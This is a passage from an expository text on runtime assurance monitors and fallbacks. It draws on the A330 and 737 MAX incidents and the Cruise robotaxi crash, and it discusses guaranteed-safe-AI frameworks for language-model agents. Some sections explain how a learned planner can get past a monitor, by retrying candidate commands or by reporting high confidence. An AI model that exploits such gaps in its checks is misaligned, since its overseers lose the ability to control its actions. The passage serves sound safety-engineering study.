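2. If either angle differs too much from the middle one of the three, they keep using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasts for more than 1 second, they reject the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accept the next angles from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3.

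The computers did not reject a unit for a false value that lasted less than a second, and they accepted another false value if it was present 1.2 seconds after the first one began. In the simulation that matched the first pitch-down, unit 1 supplied an angle of 50.6 degrees and unit 2 supplied the correct angle of 2.3 degrees, for an average of about 26. The computers switch off the stall protection only if the angle they are using is above 30 degrees, so the protection stayed on. They moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees, and the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

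The backups had the same weakness. Each computer has two channels that do the same calculations and compare results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from one specification. Their results did eventually differ, because the channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, and other computers took over. But those computers used the same procedure, and one of them was in control during the second pitch-down.

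The A330's stall protection closely resembles runtime assurance. It compares an estimated state with a boundary and overrides an unverified component, the human pilot, when the estimate crosses that boundary. But the same computers fly the aircraft, check it and correct it, while the Simplex architecture separates these jobs. The stall protection also contributed only 4 of the 10 degrees. The rest came from a related mechanism that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed.

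The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. That rate would be far too high for a failure that could destroy an aircraft, but the ATSB judged a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, for example, the stall protection waits two seconds before acting, and by then the computers would have rejected a unit that kept sending false values. Airbus's original reviews, safety assessment and simulations had all missed the flaw, and Airbus has since redesigned the procedure.

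### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack was high. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which gave wrong readings in both accidents.

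A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Indonesian aircraft. According to the US accident investigator, the NTSB, the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft had lost its vane after hitting an object, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian final report did not include the evidence for this.

The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains how one false reading led to many commands. MCAS reset when the pilots released the switch they had used to correct the stabiliser. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. The movements added up until the pilots could no longer counteract them with the elevators alone.

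MCAS depended on sensing in the same way as the A330's protection, because it acted on the controls when an estimate crossed a threshold. It resembles runtime assurance much less than that protection does, though. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as part of a system that improves how the aircraft handles at certain speeds and angles of attack. It did not check the pilots' commands against a safe region or hand control to a verified fallback.

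Boeing made three changes to MCAS that bear on this dependence. It now uses both of the aircraft's sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The first change makes a false activation less likely, and the other two limit the damage if one happens. Designers of other fallbacks can likewise test what the fallback does when it starts from a state other than the one the monitor reports. This test matters more for lowering an aircraft's nose, which is only right if the nose is too high, than for braking a warehouse robot in an empty aisle, which is harmless.

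GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that Indonesian investigators found MCAS's reliance on one sensor had met all certification requirements. That judgement rested partly on assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction, which turned out to be incorrect. The braking limit in the rules for following distance also depends on a guess about what people will do.

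### Shared cameras and shared maps

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several parts meant to back each other up. Suppose a warehouse robot's planner and monitor each fail to detect one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same person only once in a million. If they use the same camera and person-detection network, they miss the same people, so both miss one person in 1,000.

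The Simplex guarantee does not cover this failure. It holds for any command the learned component sends, but here a learned network also supplies the state that the monitor checks. If the network's output wrongly shows an empty aisle, the planner outputs a full-speed command, and the monitor simulates braking in the same empty aisle and accepts the command. A map shared by the planner and monitor can cause the same failure if staff have put up a new shelf since its last update. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that common-mode failures can arise when a world model shares data and internal representations with the part that chooses or scores actions. They say the value of evidence from a model used to evaluate a system depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of that system.

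Separate sensors help, but they can still fail together. Dust may blind a camera and a laser scanner at once, and both may lose power from the same supply. The A330's complicated procedure was an attempt to avoid a common-cause error. Airbus averaged the angles from units 1 and 2 instead of taking the middle of all three, which is a simpler and common technique, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even if the left sensor gave a better reading. Airbus had to add the rules about false values to protect the average.

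Designers also have to decide what happens when sensors disagree. With two sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree but can't identify which one is wrong. The A330's computers turn off some protections when they can't provide them reliably, and the pilots fly without those protections. That is reasonable with trained pilots, but turning off a robot's monitor would leave an unverified network in sole control. The robot has to switch to its fallback instead, and the fallback may need the sensors that have just failed.

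### Ten tries at a 5 percent test

Even working sensors are noisy, so a monitor that relies on them will sometimes approve a bad command. Wan, Xie and colleagues examine what happens when the learned component can keep proposing commands (*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, unrefereed draft, September 2026). They call a command viable if carrying it out obeys the rules and leaves the fallback able to keep the machine safe.

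Suppose a robot is at a junction of ten aisles, all of them blocked, and has one noisy reading for each. The monitor tests each proposed aisle on its own reading and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The planner proposes the first aisle, then the second if the monitor refuses, and so on. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor approves at least one blocked aisle in k tries is

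1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

The table compares this with two other possibilities. The errors might always coincide, or they might never coincide, which is the worst case.

| Tries | Errors always coincide | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1 |

A planner can mislead the monitor without trying to if it generates several candidates or tries again after a refusal, as many planners do. The classic Simplex monitor avoids this problem because it checks only one command per step, using a fixed rule and a state that is assumed to be known exactly.

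### Certifying a whole set of commands

Engineers can fix this by certifying all the permitted commands together. Before each decision, the monitor produces a set Â of permitted commands, and the engineers limit the probability that Â contains any non-viable command. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the highest probability with which any learned component could choose a non-viable command. This is because a component with perfect knowledge could always pick a non-viable command when Â contains one, and no component can pick one otherwise, however many times it tries.

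For the ten aisles, the engineers could lower each test's maximum chance of approving a blocked aisle from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of approving at least one blocked aisle would then be at most 5 percent, no matter how the errors were related, but the monitor would also refuse more clear aisles.

Wan and colleagues recommend putting the uncertainty into the state instead. The monitor computes a set C of all states consistent with its readings, and permits only commands that are viable in all of them. If this check is a fixed calculation that the engineers have verified, a bad command can pass only when the true state is outside C. The confidence level has to apply to C as a whole, because if engineers build it from separate 95 percent intervals for 13 quantities with independent errors, all 13 intervals are correct only 51 percent of the time.

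Over a whole run of T steps, the probability of breaking a rule is then at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ bounds the probability that the true state is ever outside C during the run. Each ε bounds the probability that, at that step, the monitor permits a command that is not viable in at least one state in C, and it is zero if the check is a fixed, correct calculation. η is the risk remaining in the engineers' proof that the rules hold as long as the machine carries out only viable commands or uses the fallback as designed.

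Nothing in this bound refers to the learned component, so the bound holds even if owners replace the component in the middle of a run. The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The learned component has no route to the motors except through the monitor, and the fallback takes over whenever a command is outside the permitted set.
- The learned component cannot enlarge the permitted set by supplying unverified information. For example, if the monitor skips its check whenever a network reports high confidence, a network that always reports high confidence has bypassed it.
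- The limits on Γ, the ε values and η hold for every possible learned component.

The last condition is easy to break when engineers measure sensing errors in service. Suppose they test a monitor's camera for a year while the network steers the robot only through well-lit main aisles. After retraining, the network steers it along a shortcut through a dark aisle, where the camera is much less accurate. The measured error rate no longer applies, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Wan and colleagues warn that error limits calibrated on one system's behaviour do not by themselves satisfy this condition. Engineers can use limits that hold wherever the robot goes, or add a rule that keeps it out of dark aisles.

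Their claim that certifying whole sets is necessary holds only for limiting how often non-viable commands get through, and such commands do not always cause harm.

### When safe and unsafe states produce similar readings

The same draft shows that some sensing problems have no solution in the monitor. Suppose a robot reaches a doorway covered by a plastic curtain. In state x nobody is behind it, and in state x′ somebody is. The command a, to drive through at full speed, is viable in x but not in x′. Wan and colleagues define three quantities:

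- The error ᾱ is an upper limit on the probability, in state x′, that the permitted set contains any command that is not viable.
- The usefulness 1 − β is a lower limit on the probability, in state x, that the permitted set contains a. The loss of usefulness is β.
- The distinguishability δ is the total variation distance between what the monitor observes in the two states. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to the same event, such as a particular signal. It is 0 if the observations are equally likely in both states and 1 if they always reveal which state is the true one.

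They prove that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Permitting a in state x′ is an error, so the monitor does it with probability at most ᾱ. The probability of any event differs by at most δ between x and x′, so the monitor permits a in state x with probability at most ᾱ + δ. The usefulness 1 − β therefore cannot exceed ᾱ + δ.

With an error of 0.01 and a distinguishability of 0.1, the usefulness is at most 0.11, so when nobody is behind the curtain, the monitor can let the robot through at full speed no more than 11 percent of the time. This limit applies to one command in one situation, not to the robot's whole working day.

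A sensor could reach this limit if it gave a "clear" signal 11 percent of the time when nobody was there and 1 percent of the time when somebody was. Other sensors with the same distinguishability do much worse. If an alarm sounds 15 percent of the time when somebody is there and 5 percent when nobody is, silence is only weak evidence that nobody is there. A monitor with an error of 1 percent could then let the robot through only about 1.1 percent of the time when nobody is there.

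Taking more readings can help the monitor tell two states apart, but slowly. For a standard model of sensor noise, Wan and colleagues' upper limit on distinguishability doubles only when the monitor takes four times as many readings. If the two states look the same on every available sensor, more readings don't help.

The robot can still be safe at the doorway. The owners could lock the area behind the curtain so that nobody can be there, which rules out x′. The monitor could also permit only commands that are viable in both states, such as moving through slowly enough to stop on contact. If no such command exists, the fallback takes over. These options require money or time, whereas a better sensor raises the limit itself. If the distinguishability were 0.9, the monitor could let the robot through up to 91 percent of the time with the same error.

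### Monitors that learn when to intervene

Engineers can also train a monitor to decide when to intervene. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box around its planned route. The fallback ended the flight by switching off the rotors and opening a parachute. Without protection, random winds blew the drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights.

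The monitor scored its two options, continuing and opening the parachute, by adding up weighted measurements of the drone's velocity, its distance from the sides of the box and the wind. Lazarus and colleagues chose this simple form over a deep neural network because people can inspect and verify it. They set the weights by reinforcement learning, in which the monitor lost 1 point if the drone left the box and c points if it opened the parachute.

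The value of c determines the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose the parachute always keeps the drone inside the box and the monitor has only one chance to use it. The monitor should then open it whenever the probability of leaving is greater than c. If c is 0.1, the monitor will open the parachute even when almost nine out of ten such flights would have stayed inside. If c is 0.5, it will accept almost an even chance of leaving. Training finds good weights for a given c, but someone has to choose c by deciding how many needless parachute landings to accept to prevent one escape.

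False alarms also disrupted the training. The learner tries random actions to discover their effects, but opening the parachute ends the flight. Even with a 1 percent chance of opening at each step, the parachute is almost certain to open within 500 steps, so the learner rarely completed a mission and at first opened the parachute on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the training with recorded flights in which a simple rule controlled the parachute.

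That rule opened the parachute when the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge, and it was also the baseline in the final tests. The learned monitor did consistently better across a range of settings, though Lazarus and colleagues show this only as a curve, without giving numbers. The rule was easy to beat because it ignored speed, which is also why a fixed margin failed for the vehicle and the wall. A monitor that simulated the parachute's descent would have been a harder test. The simulated parachute also slowed only the drone's fall, whereas a real one would drift with the wind and might carry the drone out of the box.

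The strong winds also made false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in service. Suppose a monitor opens the parachute on 95 percent of the flights that would otherwise leave the box and on 5 percent of the others. If a quarter of flights would leave the box, about six in seven parachute landings are necessary. If only one flight in 1,000 would leave, the same monitor causes more than 50 needless landings for every necessary one.

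## Fallbacks when stopping is not safe

After a monitor refuses a command, the machine still has to do something. The fourth premise of the argument for envelopes is that an acceptable fallback exists. The vehicle approaching the wall has an easy one, because it can brake and stand still indefinitely. Many machines cannot do this, and even when a machine can, standing still can do harm.

### What a fallback has to provide

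The fallback must be able to bring the machine from any state in the safe region to a resting condition, using only commands that the actuators can carry out and without breaking any rule on the way. The machine must then be able to stay in that condition indefinitely, as in the backup sets described earlier, or at least until help comes.

If a machine can only wait for help, it must be able to wait safely for longer than help could take to arrive. An aircraft with enough fuel to circle for 40 minutes is safe only if somebody can take control and land it within that time. Engineers can measure how long the machine can wait, but how long help takes depends on how many people are on duty, how far away they are and whether they can contact the machine, so the safety argument has to cover the organisation providing the help as well as the machine.

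### Places to wait

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and a group of fast aircraft could fly in circles that don't intersect while people work out what to do. The table adds two harder cases.

| Machine | Resting condition | How long it lasts | What could make it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | Stopped | Indefinitely | Traffic behind it, a fire engine that can't pass, a person underneath |
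| Aircraft | Holding circle | Until fuel runs low | Other aircraft in the same airspace |
| Satellite near another satellite | An orbit that stays clear without thrust | Until small disturbances build up | An error in the measured position or speed |
| Drug pump | A preset dose, or none | Depends on the drug | A patient who needs more or less than the preset dose |

A satellite can't stop. Suppose one satellite is inspecting another from 10 metres above, at rest relative to it, and switches off its engine. The standard equations for relative motion in a circular orbit put it about 380 metres behind the other satellite after one revolution. If it had started 380 metres ahead and 10 metres above, the same drift would have brought it to about 10 metres from the other satellite. The fallback therefore needs to fire the engine briefly to reach an orbit that doesn't drift before leaving the engine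 off.

With a drug pump, both dosing and not dosing can harm the patient. The fallback in the artificial pancreas described earlier switched the pump off, which protects against low blood sugar. But without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours.

A preset dose might be safer than none. In a simple model, the pump adds a drug at a rate r and the body clears it at a rate k times its concentration c:

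ċ = r − kc

The concentration then settles at r/k. If it has to stay between a lower limit L and an upper limit M, and k varies between patients from k₁ to k₂, a single preset rate is safe for all of them only if r/k₂ ≥ L and r/k₁ ≤ M. Such a rate exists only when

k₂/k₁ ≤ M/L

If the limits are 2 and 6, a preset rate can work when some patients clear the drug twice as fast as others, but not when some clear it four times as fast. In the second case, the fallback would have to measure the patient's response and adjust the dose, which is the job the engineers gave the learned component.

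### The robotaxi that moved again

The self-driving industry calls a vehicle's resting condition a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The lights turned green, and as both cars drove through the junction, a woman stepped onto the pedestrian crossing on the far side against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

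Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the crash analysis it had hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to do. The robotaxi's software tracked the Nissan and the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before contact because its sensors showed something in the road ahead, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would not have hit her if it had braked when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, although a human driver would probably not have reacted in time.

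| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the car was hit. It inferred this from the tracked object's position just before contact. At that moment, the laser sensors supplying this position detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although she was in front of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane.

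The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

The software also no longer classified the object as a pedestrian, but this made no difference to what the car did next, because after a collision it treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. So its designers had allowed the car to pull over after some impacts that might have involved a person.

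During the pullover, a left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped because the software treated the wheel speeds as a sign of a mechanical problem. According to a law firm's report released with Exponent's analysis, Cruise's chief executive reportedly told colleagues that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

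### Out of traffic or standing still

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It identified the root cause of the second movement as the car mistaking the collision for a side impact. The choice of fallback mattered as well as this apparent sensing failure, because sensing is often at its worst just after a collision and the designers had to decide what the car should do when the evidence was poor. They had, in effect, specified that after this kind of impact a car was safer out of traffic than standing still. That is reasonable if another car has scraped its door, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind.

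Whether the car should move depends on how the harm of dragging a person compares with the harm of waiting in the lane. If dragging a person is 100 times as bad as the expected harm from waiting, the car should move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 percent. The car cannot get the figure of 100 from its sensors. Koopman recommends a stricter rule that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it.

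Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, changing its definition of a safe response only after the old definition had contributed to serious injuries. NHTSA (2023), the US road-safety regulator, wrote in its recall letter that additional movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

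Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, as Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. Such omissions are especially damaging for fallbacks because real examples of their use are scarce. NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, and only five involved a collision.

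The crash also exposes a gap in the theory. An invariance proof for a fallback covers only states inside the safe region, and a car that has just hit somebody is outside it. Designers therefore have to specify separately what the machine should do after a rule has been broken.

### Handing control to a person

Handing control to a human may not spare designers these choices, because the human may respond too late. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to hazards they expected, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected ones at night. Those drivers were already driving, but someone who takes over from a machine first has to find out what is happening.

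The vehicle and the wall show what this delay costs. At 8 units from the wall, the highest safe speed is 4 if braking starts at once. If the vehicle coasts for 2 units of time while a person takes over, it must be able to cover that distance and still stop, so

2v + v²/2 ≤ 8

and the highest safe speed falls to about 2.5. If the person might not respond at all, no speed is safe unless the vehicle has another fallback.

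People become less attentive as automation improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, but takes away the practice they need to do those tasks well. She also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. A remote operator who handles one emergency a month is likely to be slower than one who handles ten a day.

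People are much more useful once the machine has reached a resting condition, because they have time to think. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging entirely. This check would not have required unusual skill. Exponent says an alert driver would have noticed some sort of impact and not driven on without investigating.

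Somebody also has to call for help. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted emergency services, although the remote staff had seen and heard the collision. A bystander called emergency services. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff, through the car's communication link, to keep the car still.

### When a whole fleet stops

A car that waits for a person after every doubtful event will sometimes block the road. Koopman cites an August 2023 *Los Angeles Times* report about a long line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach. He suggests that criticism of such incidents could have led designers to make the cars move out of the way quickly after a crash. If so, trying to fix one resting condition helped make another one dangerous.

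The number of cars stopped at once depends on whether their problems are independent. Suppose a company runs 300 cars, and each needs its fallback once in 100 hours and waits 20 minutes for recovery. If the problems are independent, on average one car is stopped at any time. If all the cars depend on the same mobile network and it fails, all 300 stop together. Crews that can recover 30 cars an hour would need ten hours to clear them. The time until help arrives, A, is therefore longest when the most cars are waiting.

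A safety proof for each car doesn't cover several cars stopping close together, because one car's state doesn't include how many others have stopped nearby. Even if each car leaves enough room for a fire engine to pass, two cars that stop side by side may not. Designers can add a rule for the whole fleet, such as a limit on the number of cars in a narrow street. They can also give the cars a way to reach the roadside without the network. Mehmood and colleagues' aircraft avoid a similar problem because their holding circles are planned together. If each aircraft chose its own circle, two circles could cross.

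### How capable a fallback has to be

One objection to the whole approach is that if designers cannot list everything the machine might meet, a good fallback must be as capable as the component it replaces. A car should not stop on a railway line or in a burning tunnel, but it should stay still if a person is underneath it, and the fallback would have to recognise all these situations. Koopman says that automating what a car does after a collision requires robust sensing and somewhat different prediction capabilities from ordinary driving. If engineers could verify software with those abilities, they could use it to drive the car instead of keeping it as a fallback.

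The usual reply is that a fallback only has to reach safety and can ignore the task, as the backup planner in Black-Box Simplex does. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this generally makes a safety mechanism easier to verify than a controller designed for performance. From each state, the fallback needs just one plan that works, even if it is slow or uncomfortable, or takes the machine away from its destination.

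This reply is strongest when designers can keep the machine where a simple fallback will work. For example, they could let a car enter a railway crossing only when there is room for it on the far side. If the car then needs its fallback while on the tracks, it can drive forward into that space before stopping. The fallback doesn't need to recognise trains, although the monitor has to check that the space stays clear. But the car will sometimes wait at a crossing that a human driver would have entered.

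The reply fails when no simple resting condition exists, as with the drug that some patients clear four times as fast as others. It also fails when other people can take the machine outside its safe region, as the Nissan's driver did. Designers can then keep a trained person at the controls, restrict where the machine operates, or accept a fallback that reduces harm but doesn't prevent it.

But a more capable fallback isn't always safer. Cruise's pullover was more sophisticated than stopping, and it relied on an object tracker, an impact classifier and a map, all of which were wrong that evening. A rule to stand still after any collision until a person had checked would have needed none of them. The same rule would leave a car on a railway line if another vehicle had pushed it there, so its designers would have to decide whether to add an exception and how the car would recognise when it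 applied.

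## Envelopes for general-purpose AI systems

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as running code, sending a message or buying something. Suppose an agent runs an online shop whose owner requires that its account never be overdrawn. The account holds £10,000, sales bring in £50 a day, and the agent has ordered stock for which £12,000 is due in 30 days. The shop is obeying the rule today, but it will be £500 short when the bill is due. Unless the agent can still cancel the order, the shop is in its constraint set but outside its viability kernel, like the vehicle that is going too fast to stop before the wall.

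The method carries over well to this harm. The state is the account balance and the payments the shop owes, and the fallback is to stop buying and cancel orders. The monitor blocks any purchase that would leave the fallback unable to keep the account in credit. The monitor's sales forecast will be less reliable than an estimate of braking distance, but the owner can allow for that with a margin.

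The same agent could also mislead a customer or publish someone's address, and neither would show up in a bank balance. A general-purpose system can do harm in so many ways that its designers may not know which quantities to include in the state.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for AI systems of every kind. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model or a bound on the probability that it fails to. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, the equations of motion were the world model, the rule about the wall was the specification, and the proof that the region was invariant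 was the verifier's output. As with runtime assurance, it doesn't matter how the AI system was built.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the grades.

| Part | Near the bottom | In between | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
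| Specification | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier that provides at least a known limit on how much it has left unchecked after a finite time. Dalrymple and colleagues also grade specifications, and their top grade would be a complete solution to the specification problem. Envelopes usually use handwritten rules for limited properties, which are four grades lower on that scale.

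The paper's examples differ greatly in how much specification they save. A machine that makes DNA to order should reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen. The harm is fairly narrow, and refusing a doubtful order is usually a safe fallback. But the specifications for a household robot and a medical system describe the whole task. The robot's includes cleaning rooms and fetching things, and the medical system's requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments. The paper uses "safety" broadly, to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour, so a guaranteed safe system may need much more specification than an envelope does.

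Translating a program from one language to another is an easier case. The new program must do what the old one does, so the old program supplies most of the specification, and a checker can reject a bad translation before anyone runs it. This resembles the sorting example, where a wrong answer did no harm. Researchers have translated and checked some simple programs this way, but the general problem remains open.

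In this framework, unlike in a Simplex architecture, runtime monitors check for signs that the world model is wrong, because the proof depends on the model being accurate. If they find any, a trustworthy backup has to bring the system to a safe state. In the paper's driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

Designers can also approve a system for a limited period and require fresh verification before it continues. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, a system proven safe over n steps will meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least

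(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1 percent, that is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000.

### Whether prohibitions could be enough

David Dalrymple, who also writes as davidad, had earlier suggested that preventing catastrophe might need far less than a full account of human values. He called this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), a draft that he has since described as largely outdated. "Deontic" refers to what is permitted and forbidden. The hypothesis is that, given a good enough world model, there is a set of features of any finite course of events, each scored at zero or below, with three properties:

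- People can understand the features.
- If every feature is near zero, humanity is very likely to survive.
- Attainable technology can bring all the features to zero with high probability.

The highest possible score is zero, which means that a rule is fully obeyed. For the vehicle and the wall, the score could be zero if the vehicle stayed on the near side and otherwise minus the distance by which it overshot, so the system would gain nothing by stopping further from the wall. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising for it. The cap doesn't apply to the task reward, which can still push the system towards the nearest unblocked strategy.

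Dalrymple compares this with protecting someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which doesn't require understanding music. This works because loudness is the main way that music damages hearing, and a cheap meter can measure it. The hypothesis requires that catastrophes also have a manageable number of causes that people can define and measure.

The rules he hoped for concern boundaries, and *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* describes his plan to represent these with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of a system must pass, so it can represent a person's boundary. A rule against breaching it would forbid violence and releasing a pandemic virus. The rule would not require the AI to cure cancer, which develops inside the boundary, so it leaves out much of ethics.

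This is easy to understand in outline, but working out the details means putting back some of what it leaves out. Surgery breaches the boundary with the patient's consent, so someone has to define consent. Lies and truths both reach people through their eyes and ears, so forbidding all such influence would forbid conversation. If all of it were permitted, an AI could talk a technician into opening a laboratory's freezer.

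The second property, sufficiency, is the hardest to establish. A commenter on the same post objected that no finite set of rules would ensure survival, but Dalrymple claimed only a high probability of it and wanted the rules to buy time while people worked on a better solution. A more specific problem is that the features cover a finite course of events, so an AI could obey every rule for a month and leave the world in a state where disaster was unavoidable the next month. Simulated fallbacks avoid this problem by ending in a backup set, such as a vehicle standing still. The equivalent for a society might be that people can still correct or replace the AI, but that is much harder to define than zero speed.

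The third property can fail if the rules are too strict. Some people will die next year whatever an AI does, so a rule that nobody may die has an empty viability kernel. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This makes the rule achievable, but someone has to define "nothing". If an AI already runs a hospital's ventilators, doing nothing could mean leaving them at their present settings or turning them off.

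Another approach is to give the AI itself familiar moral prohibitions. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that the connection between following such a morality and behaving safely is weaker than it looks. He discusses an AI with moral rules of its own, whereas a verifier would check Dalrymple's rules from outside. Still, a list of prohibitions that philosophers find plausible would need separate evidence that it prevents catastrophe. Dalrymple was optimistic because of progress in defining boundaries mathematically, and he had no finished list to test.

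### A bound on harm when the right theory is unknown

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a guarantee that holds even when nobody knows which theory of the world, or of harm, is correct. If they averaged every theory's estimate of the harm an action would do, low estimates from the wrong theories could outweigh a high estimate from the correct one. If they always used the highest estimate, a single bad theory could block every action. They therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible given the evidence.

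Each theory has a prior probability, which it receives before there is any data, and a posterior probability, which Bayes' rule updates after each observation. Rank the theories by posterior. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let p be the prior of the true theory. If α is less than δp, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

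true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

The monitor refuses an action if the right-hand side is above a chosen threshold.

The proof uses one divided by the true theory's posterior, which does not rise on average if that theory generates the data. This quantity starts at 1/p, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below δp, which is more than α. Because all the posteriors add up to 1, any theory with a posterior above α counts as plausible. In that case, the true theory is always among the plausible ones, and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

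Suppose there are three theories with equal priors, and after some observations the agent proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.25 | 2% |
| Third | 0.05 | 40% |

The average, weighted by the posteriors, is about 2.6 percent. With α at 0.1, the third theory is not plausible enough to count, so the bound is 2 percent, with a guarantee of just under 70 percent. Lowering α to 0.04 includes the third theory, which raises the bound to 40 percent and the guarantee to just under 88 percent. More confidence therefore means more refusals, and the problem grows with the number of theories. With a million equally likely theories, 95 percent confidence requires an α below 0.00000005, so the monitor has to take into account almost any theory that the evidence has not practically ruled out.

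The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and the monitor to calculate the posteriors correctly. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for observations that are independent and come from one fixed distribution. This version doesn't require choosing α, but it holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give the number needed. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

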